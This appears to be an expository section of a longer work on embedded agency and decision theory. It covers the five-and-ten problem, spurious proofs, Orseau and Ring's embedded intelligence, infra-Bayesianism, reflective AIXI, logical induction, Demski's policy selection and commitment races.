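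## Can a program be chosen without a designer outside the world?

The designers in the previous section stood outside the games their programs played, even when a predictor had studied them beforehand. Bounded optimality requires such an outside designer. The alternative is an agent that evaluates its own program while running it, inside the world the program affects. This agent has to ask what would happen if it did something it isn't going to do.

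### The five-and-ten problem

The operation arg max takes a function from options to scores and returns the option with the highest score. Alexei, the video game player from the first section, has such a function, which covers even the button presses he never tries. Russell and Subramanian's designer has one too. But Emmy, the embedded agent, has only a world in which she performs one act. *Embedded Agency* calls applying arg max to such a world a "type error", a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input.

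The five-and-ten problem illustrates what can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent runs this program:

- Search for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5, the payoff is x, and if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
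- If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

If the agent searches for such a proof for long enough, it always takes the $5, though one would expect it to find none and take the $10.

The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that a formal system able to prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true" can also prove Q. It also uses the logician's convention that "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0".

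1. Suppose Q is provable. The agent's search then finds a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. The payoff is 5, so the first half of Q is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of Q is true as well.
4. Therefore, if Q is provable, Q is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

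The logic is sound, and Q is true, since the agent does leave the $10 behind. The agent errs by treating Q as information about what the $10 would have paid. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Searching for longer doesn't help, because it makes it more certain that the agent will find one.

An agent that uses probabilities can get stuck in a simpler way. To calculate what it should expect if it takes the $5, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the $5. If it already knows that it will take the $10, that probability is zero, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

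Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs:

- The agent could look for short proofs first and take whichever bill the first proof favours. This works in the simple world above. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the world's code is harder to analyse, so in a more complicated world the agent may find one first.
- The agent could remain slightly uncertain about its own act. Suppose it nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be insane, and this expectation may be the only reason it goes left.
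- The agent could try each act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. But an act can have different consequences when it is a rare accident. An interviewer who can read the source code of a would-be security guard might overlook a random, one-off theft but wouldn't hire a habitual thief.

A designer has none of these difficulties. A program that always takes the $5 scores 5 and one that always takes the $10 scores 10, so the designer installs the second. The designer never has to ask what the $5 program would have earned if it had taken the $10. The agent can't use this method because it can't observe the function from its acts to its payoffs from inside the world.

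### Choosing by proof

An agent that searches for proofs can avoid the trap if its program is better designed. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a version of UDT that receives descriptions of the world's program and the agent's program. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it considers the available acts one by one and looks for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the act implies the outcome. It returns the first act for which a proof exists.

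In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical agent, with the payoffs used earlier, the procedure first looks for a proof that some action yields the best outcome, 3. It finds none for cooperating, and none for defecting, since the other agent would defect too. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. The procedure doesn't need a separate premise that the opponent is a copy, because finding the proof requires deriving what the opponent's code does.

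This answers part of Drescher's objection from the previous section. If the predictor's fixed program, S₁, has the same code as the agent's program, S, the formal system can prove that their outputs match, so it doesn't matter which one the world program mentions. But if the predictor's program is written differently, there may be no proof that it always agrees with the agent's.

Spurious proofs can still make the procedure give a wrong answer when it evaluates somebody else's program. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always outputs Low. The system can prove that this agent never outputs Medium, and therefore that "if the agent outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the best act.

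The problem disappears if the agent being evaluated is the procedure itself. If the system could prove that the agent doesn't perform some act, it could also prove that this act implies the best outcome. The procedure would then return either that act, which would contradict the first proof, or another act with a proof of the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome anyway, or the system can't prove that the agent avoids any act, and every proof the procedure finds is genuine. In the five-and-ten problem, the procedure looks for an act that implies a payoff of 10, finds that taking the $10 does, and takes it.

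Here the agent computes the maximum, and the proof search finds the agent's copies. But somebody has to give the agent a complete description of its world, and the agent needs a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein also doubt whether logical implication is the right way to define what would happen if a program returned something else. They don't know how to extend the method to worlds with chance events, where the agent would again have to condition on zero-probability acts.

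### Letting the environment compute the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) describe their definition of intelligence as incorporating and going beyond bounded optimality. They begin with a program that can rewrite itself and runs on a machine with fixed limits on time and memory. They then let the environment rewrite the program too. At each step the program proposes its next version, and the environment determines the actual next version. At this stage an outside device still runs the program. Finally, they remove the device, so that the environment computes the agent just as it computes everything else.

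Write πₜ for the contents of the agent's memory at time t. The value of a history is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

summed over all possible πₜ. Here ρ gives the probability of each next state, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value, among those no longer than a fixed number of bits. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit as the number of bits that human programmers are prepared to write.

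The formula contains no acts or observations. It also has no limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The programmers set the cells in a small square, and the rules determine what happens next. If utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, the best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn to avoid them. The agent can also drift across the grid, and its boundary with the environment may blur or vanish.

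The formula needs no special treatment for a predictor that reads π₁. If the predictor fills Newcomb's opaque box only when the program it reads one-boxes, ρ assigns a high probability to a full box given such a program, and the formula favours one-boxing. If the predictor made its forecast before the programmers chose π₁, whoever writes ρ has to choose between the evidential and causal weights of the previous section.

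Predictors also rule out an agent that is best in every environment. Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1.

Orseau and Ring write that "genuine choice is exercised only by those processes" that define the initial program, such as its programmers, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. Their definition avoids the five-and-ten problem by giving each possible agent a value and selecting the agent with the highest value, so the selected agent may or may not reason about itself. But this is still the designer's method, and Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside.

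Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes a different criticism. He says Orseau and Ring describe the problem humans face when they build an embedded agent, but that their description requires a distribution ρ that already expresses what those humans believe about the world. Their description therefore reveals little about "naturalized induction", the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains and computes it. Orseau and Ring themselves say they greatly lack insight into ρ.

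Soares lists three open questions about naturalized induction. Which possible worlds contain a given program, and what does it mean for a world to contain one? How should one score an agent's predictions if the world can alter the agent, or if the agent can make the world easier to predict? How much weight should each possible world get? An ordinary learner doesn't solve the problem. If it considers only worlds that take at most a certain number of computing steps between its observations, it needs more steps than that to run them all, so it assigns probability zero to any world that contains it.

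In the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, a commenter asked why a theory needs to handle cases without fixed channels between the agent and the world. The commenter described a UDT agent with such channels, which encodes its sensory data digitally, computes the best map from inputs to outputs, applies the map and sends the result to its actuators.

Soares gives one possible reason in his "Heating Up" game. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or do an enormous calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. Whether the agent can do the calculation without overheating depends on its hardware, and heat isn't one of the outputs it chooses.

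Russell and Subramanian's original formula can't represent this game either, because two programs that crack the box at the same moment get the same score even if one runs much hotter. A designer using Orseau and Ring's formula can include the heat in ρ. Their definition therefore goes beyond bounded optimality by eliminating the separate machine, but it keeps the outside designer, who still provides ρ and u and compares the programs.

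### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

An agent can include its own behaviour in its model of the world instead of comparing programs from outside. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that takes a series of acts in a world with a hidden state. The model assigns a probability to each of the agent's own acts in each hidden state. They assume that the model gives every act a probability above zero, which rules out the division of zero by zero.

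They define two evidential theories for such an agent, which differ in what they condition on when predicting the next observation:

- Action-evidential theory conditions on the history so far and the next act.
- Policy-evidential theory conditions on the history so far, the next act and everything the agent's policy prescribes for later.

Causal theory has only one version, because setting a later act by intervention gives no evidence about the hidden state.

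Their main example involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has it with probability 0.5, and a doctor can cure it. If the agent stays at home, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and with certainty if healthy. Infected agents pet the kitten 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility, seeing the doctor subtracts 4, and an untreated infection subtracts 10. Once the kitten appears, both evidential theories recommend against petting it, since petting is a sign of infection, but they differ on whether the agent should see the doctor.

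Imagine 1,000 agents who stay at home. Of the 500 infected ones, 400 fall ill without meeting a kitten and 100 meet one. All 500 healthy agents meet one. Among those who meet a kitten and leave it alone, 20 are infected and 400 are healthy. Action-evidential theory ignores the later decision when it predicts whether a kitten will appear, so it values staying at home at

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (20/420) × (−10) ≈ −4.3.

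This is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor. Policy-evidential theory treats the plan not to pet as evidence of health from the start. Everitt and colleagues calculate a value of about −3.5, which is better than −4, so an agent following this theory stays at home.

The second figure depends on how the model treats the 400 agents who fall ill. Everitt and colleagues give them another choice, which has no effect, and assume that half of them make the choice that matches the policy. The agents who follow the policy are then these 200, plus the 20 infected and 400 healthy agents who meet a kitten and leave it alone. Of these 620 agents, 220 are infected, so the value is −10 × 220/620 ≈ −3.5. Without the extra choice, all 400 count as following the policy because they never meet a kitten to pet and, as in the five-and-ten problem, a conditional counts as true when its "if" clause is false.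 The value is then −10 × 420/820 ≈ −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor as well.

Policy-evidential theory also differs from UDT, although both consider whole policies. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. A policy of looking and then one-boxing has an initial policy-evidential value of $990,000, the highest available. But a policy-evidential agent chooses again at each step, and once it has seen a full box, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. It foresees that it would take both, so it avoids looking. An agent that followed the policy with the best initial score could look and still take one box.

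In all these theories the agent computes its own maximum, and a predictor appears as a correlation between the agent's acts and the hidden state. The designer's work is now to specify the model. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can give the same probabilities for everything the agent can observe and still lead a causal agent to act differently, because one places the uncertainty in the hidden state and the other treats it as chance. They say the modeller has to choose between these treatments, and that no general principle for choosing is known. They also concede that neither causal nor evidential agents really model the environment as containing themselves. In a game against a copy of its own source code, such an agent cannot represent the logical link between itself and the copy.

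### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which she began publishing with Alexander Appel in 2020, handles worlds that depend on the policy without making the policy an input to the environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every environment, but an infra-Bayesian agent can also consider a set of environments without assigning probabilities within it. The infra-Bayesian agent scores each policy by its expected utility in the worst environment of the set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

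To represent a predictor, the set contains one environment for each forecast the predictor might have made. In each of them the forecast is fixed. An extra rule says that if the agent ever acts contrary to the forecast, it goes to "Nirvana", where its reward is infinite. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this gives:

| Policy | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing | Worst case |
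|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An environment with a false forecast is never the worst case, so the agent in effect compares only environments where the forecast is right, and takes one box.

The method works only if the agent's actions can show that a forecast is false. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the large one only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. In the environment where it forecasts the opposite, the large box is empty, so the agent takes the $1,000 and never shows what it would have done with a full box. This is the worst case whether the agent would one-box or two-box on seeing the million, so it has no reason to prefer one-boxing. If the predictor has even a tiny chance of filling the box by mistake,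 a one-boxer will sometimes see the million and leave the $1,000, which shows that the forecast was false. The infinite reward then eliminates this environment for the one-boxer, whose worst case becomes about $1,000,000.

The environments are Cartesian, and the agent computes the maximum. But the designer must still choose a set of environments for each predictor, and the Nirvana rule assumes that the forecast matches the policy. Someone who modelled the same boxes without Nirvana would get a worst case of $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and would install a two-boxer. An agent can learn which of several such sets describes its world, but only if its prior includes them.

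Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian physicalism" (2021) aims to remove the fixed channels as well. Its hypotheses cover the physical world and the outputs of computations, and the theory defines when a physical process counts as running a given program, including the agent's own. This definition addresses Drescher's question of how an agent could recognize a run of its program in Omega's laboratory. The prior and the utility function still come from outside.

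### Agents that predict their own acts

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, treats its acts as inputs to an unknown environment and never tries to explain them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct alternative, which they call "joint AIXI" and which predicts acts and observations as a single sequence. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it assigned a high probability to the agent's latest act, just as it would for an observation, so the agent's acts become evidence about its world. Much like the action-evidential agent, joint AIXI conditions on its next act but not on those it intends later.

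This can stop it from learning even a trivial environment. Suppose the environment only repeats the agent's last act, 0 or 1. AIXI's own method learns this whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictions never become reliable, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct observations falls to zero. Its hypotheses cover the acts as well as the observations, and acts that no program can generate may keep misleading it.

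They found a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment, whatever acts are chosen. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments with chance events, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose acts that prevent it from learning, since the proof that it can fail to learn assumes that an adversary picks the acts.

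The adversary is there because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but none of its hypotheses can include the agent that produces them. Wyeth and Hutter think "reflective AIXI" solves this neatly. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealized source of answers about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. The agent and its hypotheses are then equally powerful, so a world that contains the agent can be one of the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter are less impressed by Orseau and Ring's fully embedded agent. They say it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

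*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each agent holds beliefs about "universes", which include the agent itself, its environment, any other agents and how they all learn. It predicts its own actions together with its observations, then uses these predictions to plan. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the correct probabilities, even though the other agents keep changing.

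The agent accounts for copies and near-copies of itself by learning how similar other players are to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, suppose the agent believes that the other player will match its choice with probability q, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so the agent cooperates if q is above 3/4, without needing to read the other player's code.

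The agent has a reason to expect similarity before it sees any evidence. Its prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the first agent's description also serves for the second. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. They also define "embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is the best response given these similarities, and prove that their agents approach a version based on each agent's own beliefs.

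This approach comes closest to removing the designer. The agent infers its connection to a predictor from its prior and its experience, so nobody has to mark the places where the predictor runs the agent's program. But Meulemans and colleagues chose how the agent uses that connection. It follows evidential decision theory, treating its own act as evidence about similar agents. The researchers defend this choice on the grounds that the similarity is real and worth exploiting. A causal decision theorist can accept all of the agent's predictions and still deny that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate.

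The cosmic-ray problem may also return. An agent that has learned to predict itself well considers most alternative acts very unlikely, so it judges their consequences by universes in which it behaves strangely. A good act could look bad on that basis, and the agent might then never try it.

The oracle is a further obstacle, since no ordinary program can answer every question that the oracle can. Wyeth and Hutter note that one can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but they regard reflective AIXI's reliance on unlimited computing power as its main limitation, and a serious one. Such an agent can represent a universe that contains it, provided the universe also contains an oracle.

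## What if the chooser also has limited computing power?

Like Reflective AIXI, bounded optimality and UDT1.1 rely on unlimited computing power. Bounded optimality limits the program but not the designer's search for it, and UDT1.1 assumes the agent has as much time as it needs to compare every policy.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) calculates how quickly the number of policies to compare grows. Suppose an agent acts ten times, chooses between two acts each time, and sees one of two observations after each act. It may have to act after any of 1,023 histories, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. Adding an eleventh act more than squares that number.

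A real agent can examine only a tiny share of these policies, and it has to judge them before it has worked out everything its beliefs imply.

### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Hardly anyone knows whether the trillionth digit of π is even, though anyone with enough computing time could find out. Uncertainty that an agent could remove just by calculating is called "logical uncertainty". Standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them.

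Scott Garrabrant and other researchers developed a formal theory of such uncertainty, called logical induction. Demski and Pace explain in *Logical Induction* that the theory counts beliefs as good if winning bets against them takes a great deal of computation. A logical inductor is a program that simulates a betting market. The traders are programs with limited running time, and they buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical sentence is true. The price of a ticket is the inductor's probability for the sentence. Pₙ stands for all the prices after n rounds.

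Suppose tickets on "this digit of π is even" keep selling for $0.60, although about half the digits are even. A trader could sell every ticket and gain an average of $0.10 per ticket. The inductor has to set prices that no trader can exploit like this forever, so the price moves towards $0.50. Once the market has run long enough to include a calculation of a particular digit, the price of that digit's ticket goes to $0 or $1.

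Logical induction gives an agent usable probabilities for facts it hasn't calculated, which is part of what UDT's mathematical intuition, M, was missing. But it doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent's code had returned a different output.

### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of π

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto describes a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. With the earlier payoffs, Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 had it been odd. To show that the digit isn't rigged, Omega can ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then use that number to choose which digit to use.

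If the agent gives probability p to the digit being even, a policy of paying gains on average

p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100 = $10,100p − $100.

At p = 0.5, the expected value of a policy of paying is $4,950, the same as with a coin. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, the expected value is −$100. Paying is the better policy as long as p is above about 1%.

In the original game, a UDT agent can use the probabilities it had before the toss. But the digit was always odd, so there is no equivalent earlier time. An agent that knew all of mathematics from the start would refuse to pay, while one that knew only a little would pay. Whether a UDT agent pays therefore depends on how much calculation has gone into its prior.

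### Choosing a program early and running it late

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a procedure for an agent in this position:

1. Run a logical inductor for a short time, up to round f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. It could be log n, for example.
2. Use the prices at that round to estimate the expected utility of each program on a list. Every program on the list takes market prices as its input and returns an act.
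3. Select the program with the highest estimate.
4. Run the inductor on to round n, give the prices Pₙ to the selected program, and perform the act it returns.

In symbols, with l for a program on the list,

best = argmax E_f(n)(U, given that the agent selects l)

act = best(Pₙ).

Demski calls the programs on the list "policies". Each one assigns an act to each thing the agent may later learn, as a policy in UDT does, but it is also code that the agent installs in itself, so selecting a policy means selecting a program. Demski doesn't limit how long the program may run, although he thinks a limit would make sense. Most of the useful programs he considers are simple because they leave the difficult computation to the market. One of them takes whichever act has the highest expected utility at the later prices.

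The procedure has two safeguards. On rare rounds that the early market can't predict, the agent selects a program at random, so the market can learn what other programs earn. The list of programs also has to grow slowly, because otherwise most estimates would be poor and the program with the highest estimate would usually be one the market overvalued.

Suppose f(n) = log₂ n and n is 2²⁰, or about a million, so the agent selects its program at round 20. Suppose also that the digit of π is odd, and that the market needs more than 20 rounds but fewer than a million to determine this. The table shows the agent's balance if it starts with $100.

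| Program | Balance if even | Balance if odd | Average at round 20 | Average at round 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $10,100 | $0 | $5,050 | $0 |
| Refuse when asked | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Take the act that looks best at the later prices | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The third program refuses because, by the time Omega asks, the later prices show that the digit is odd, so paying would only lose $100. Omega foresees this. The agent selects the first program at round 20 and pays a million rounds later, even though it knows the digit by then. An agent that waited until the last round to select a program would refuse.

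If the digit were easy to calculate, the prices at round 20 would already reflect it, and this agent would refuse too. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays even when the digit is easier to calculate, but its choices take longer to become sensible. With f(n) = log₂ n, the early market runs for 1,000 rounds only if the later one runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Demski's results describe what the agent does as n grows without limit, so they don't show that it will behave well at any particular n.

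### Problems that the procedure handles

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent sometimes takes the $10 at random, so it can't keep believing that the $10 is worthless.

A harder test is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. Suppose the predictor runs the market only to round g(n), which is below n, and fills the opaque box if the price of "the agent takes one box" is at least $0.95. By round n, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. If the agent chooses then, the contents of the opaque box look fixed, so it takes both boxes. The price in the predictor's market therefore ends up below $0.95, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

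If the agent selects its program well before round g(n), the predictor has time to run the selection and respond to it. The agent can't yet calculate the forecast, so its early prices still link the forecast to the program it selects. It therefore selects a program that takes one box. It can also exploit the threshold by taking one box with a probability just above 95%, which earns nearly $50 more on average.

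Demski also considers a letter that a reliable predictor sends only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay the sender $100 in response. In Diffractor's figures for this case, there is a 1% chance of termites, which cost $10,000. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $199 on average, while an agent with a policy of refusing gets it only when there are termites and loses $100 on average. Paying makes the letter more common but doesn't affect the termites, so Demski's agent refuses.

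In another of Demski's cases, a creator examined the agent's code and ran it only because the agent would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Demski's procedure selects a program that plants flowers if the agent doesn't yet know at round f(n) that it exists. If the agent's axioms or first sense data already imply that it exists, it no longer has this reason to plant them.

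Demski is less sure about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks his agents might cooperate slightly more often than they expect the other player to, which would push two such agents towards full cooperation. But this isn't an equilibrium, since each would gain by cooperating slightly less. He also expects the result to change a lot if the two agents use different functions f.

### A bridge it won't cross

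The procedure fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5. But if the agent crosses because of one of its random selections, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. The agent should cross whenever it isn't selecting at random.

Demski's sketch of the failure uses Löb's theorem, as the five-and-ten argument did:

1. Suppose that by round f(n) the market has a proof that crossing is worth 0.
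2. The agent then selects a program that stays put, unless it is selecting at random.
3. So if the agent crosses, it must be selecting at random, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing is worth 0.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing is worth 0, it is true that crossing is worth 0.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable. The agent finds the proof and stops crossing.

A slower-growing f doesn't help, because any f that keeps growing will eventually reach the proof. Demski said he hadn't checked the details. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested testing it on a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth favors crossing. Demski thought this trader would lose its money as soon as the market began to prove that crossing was bad, at least if prices jump to $1 whenever a sentence is proved. He agreed that someone should check.

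### Too early and too late

The procedure partly answers the previous section's question of how an agent inside the world can compare its options as an outside designer would. Demski's agent goes back to a stage when it didn't yet know what it would do, where it can simply ask what to expect if it selects each program, as evidential decision theory recommends.

But the comparison differs from stage to stage, and Demski finds nothing that marks one stage as correct. He calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if f(n) comes after the market's beliefs have become sensible and before they include what the agent should ignore.

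An agent that selects its program too early may give too much weight to No-mega, the being from the third section that pays only those who would refuse Omega. A market that has run for only a few rounds might give No-mega a probability of 40%. Refusing then gains 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000 on average and paying gains 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970, so the agent selects a program that refuses. It will follow this program even after the market's later prices indicate that No-mega is almost certainly invented. An agent that selects too late already knows the digit and refuses for that reason.

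Readers of Demski's post suggested ways to find the right moment. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and immediately decide how to respond. Demski answered that the market's first beliefs are too crude to recognize a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, so that the market at round f(f(n)) determines how the market at round f(n) is used to select a program. Soto replied that this protects the agent from more kinds of unwelcome information but leaves the decision to an even less informed market. He thought the problem has no general solution, because an agent can't know which facts to disregard unless it has already thought hard about them or started with a lucky prior.

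Demski would rather draw on human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. The agent could let nonexistent beings control its behaviour if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

It is also unclear whether the agent would want to keep the program it selected. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. If the selected program would rather be a different program of similar speed, it could look up what the market expects the other program to do, and do the same. Demski hoped to prove some kind of consistency along these lines, but he found it unsatisfying that the agent can't keep thinking about which program to use.

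### Improving a policy a little at a time

Diffractor's series tries to avoid comparing whole policies, on the grounds that no shortcut could find the best policy in every environment. For any policy, one can invent an environment that rewards an agent for following it in every conceivable situation and punishes any deviation. Describing an arbitrary environment that responds to policies would take a list of numbers even longer than the list of policies. Diffractor says that UDT1.1 puts all this information into the prior without explaining where it comes from.

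Diffractor's remedy is to consider only environments in which changing an act in one situation shifts the probability of an observation elsewhere by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. For the agent that acts ten times, this reduces the number of entries in the description from a number over 300 digits long to roughly two million. In the fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor reduces it to roughly two thousand by recording only how each act affects expected utility, not which events it affects.

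The agent then improves its policy locally. It estimates what it is likely to do, asks which act it would be better to do slightly more often, and does that act. Suppose an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The average payoff is

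(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. An agent that improves its policy locally fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and otherwise takes the safe option. If it predicts itself well, its estimate settles near 1/4. An agent that treated the monster's preparation as fixed would fight whenever p was below 1/2. It would settle there and average only 0.5.

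Local improvement can also get stuck at a worse policy. Suppose two copies get $20 each if both choose B, $10 each if both choose A, and nothing if they differ. UDT1.1 compares the complete maps and chooses B. But a copy that thinks the other will choose B with probability below 1/3 expects more money from choosing A, and if both copies think this, they both keep choosing A. Diffractor accepts this risk and expects local improvement to do fairly well in practice, because large policy spaces offer many directions for improvement.

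The series also proposes a rule for which beliefs the agent should use. When the agent considers how its act affects its own future, it uses its present beliefs. When it considers effects on a possibility that it now knows isn't real, it uses its beliefs from the last moment before it knew. In the game with the digit of π, that is just before it calculates the digit. The agent can therefore keep learning about everything else, whereas Demski's agent selects its program at a single cut-off for all facts.

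An agent may still override its earlier self's commitment if the stakes turn out to be much higher than that earlier self expected, so a promise worth keeping to save one life might not bind it when the whole world is in danger. The proposal depends on strong assumptions, and Diffractor had not managed to combine it with a logical inductor. A December 2025 copy of Diffractor's index of the series lists five of the ten planned posts, and the algorithm was due in the eighth.

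### Commitment races

Soto argues that deciding when to stop learning is much harder when several agents must do it at once. A single agent already has to weigh how it could use a fact against what it would gain by disregarding it. If it knew that the digit of π would matter only in a quiz show, it could commit to calculating the digit during the show and forgetting it afterwards. But agents rarely know in advance where a fact will be useful.

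He uses the game of Chicken to show the problem for several agents. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 1 | 0 |
| Go straight | 2 | −10 |

A driver who finds out what the other will do and then picks the best response never crashes. But anyone who knows this can commit to going straight, and the careful driver gets 0. It may therefore seem better to commit first, before learning or even thinking about the other driver's plans. If a driver believes that the other will yield to a commitment with probability q, committing is worth

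2q − 10(1 − q) = 12q − 10.

This is greater than 0 if q is above 5/6. If both drivers start with q = 0.9, each expects 0.8 from committing, so both go straight and get −10. If one starts with 0.9 and the other with 0.5, the first commits and the second yields. In both cases each driver chooses the best policy by its own prior, so whether they crash depends only on the priors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his argument doesn't depend on agents refusing to learn. An updateless agent still has to decide in advance which facts its actions may depend on, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto had seen no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would all arrive at priors that let them coordinate.

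Another reader proposed that agents disregard what they observe but make full use of what they calculate. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would refuse to pay in the game with the digit of π, but the reader doubted that such games are common. Soto replied that bargaining can create equivalent situations. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation, and pointed out that an agent following this rule may meet others that don't.

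A third suggestion was to resist bullies. Two drivers who toss a coin to decide who swerves average 1 each. If one refuses to toss and commits to going straight, and the other then goes straight with probability r, the bully averages 2 − 12r. This is less than 1 if r is above 1/12, so a driver who expects such resistance does better by tossing the coin than by bullying. At r = 1/12, the resisting driver averages about 0.83 less than by yielding. Soto shared the intuition but noted that drivers may disagree about what is fair, and that a driver with a different standard might punish the resistance.

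One commenter thought the real obstacle was game theory, because games with several players don't reduce to a decision by one player. Soto largely accepted this. The commenter's point makes his criticism less specific to UDT, since the same obstacle affects agents that update, which avoid crashes but are easy to exploit.

### Could bounded optimality choose the moment?

Demski's whole procedure, including both runs of the market, is a program, so a designer could score versions of it that use different functions f. Suppose selecting early gains $4,950 whenever the agent meets a mugging on a digit of π, but loses an average of $50 on each of its other problems because the early beliefs are worse. Selecting early then has the higher average if more than 1% of the agent's problems are muggings. Comparing averages gives the designer a reason to prefer one f to another, which Demski's procedure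 does not provide, but the designer has to know how common muggings are.

Russell and Subramanian's universal program for unknown deadlines can't replace this knowledge. It relies on a signal at the deadline, and on later recommendations being at least as good as earlier ones. An agent gets no signal that it is about to learn something it should disregard, and in the mugging the later recommendation loses money ex ante. Asymptotic bounded optimality also assumes that a faster machine helps. But in Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor, more computing before the selection can make f(n) exceed g(n). The agent then knows the forecast when it selects a program, and it takes both boxes.

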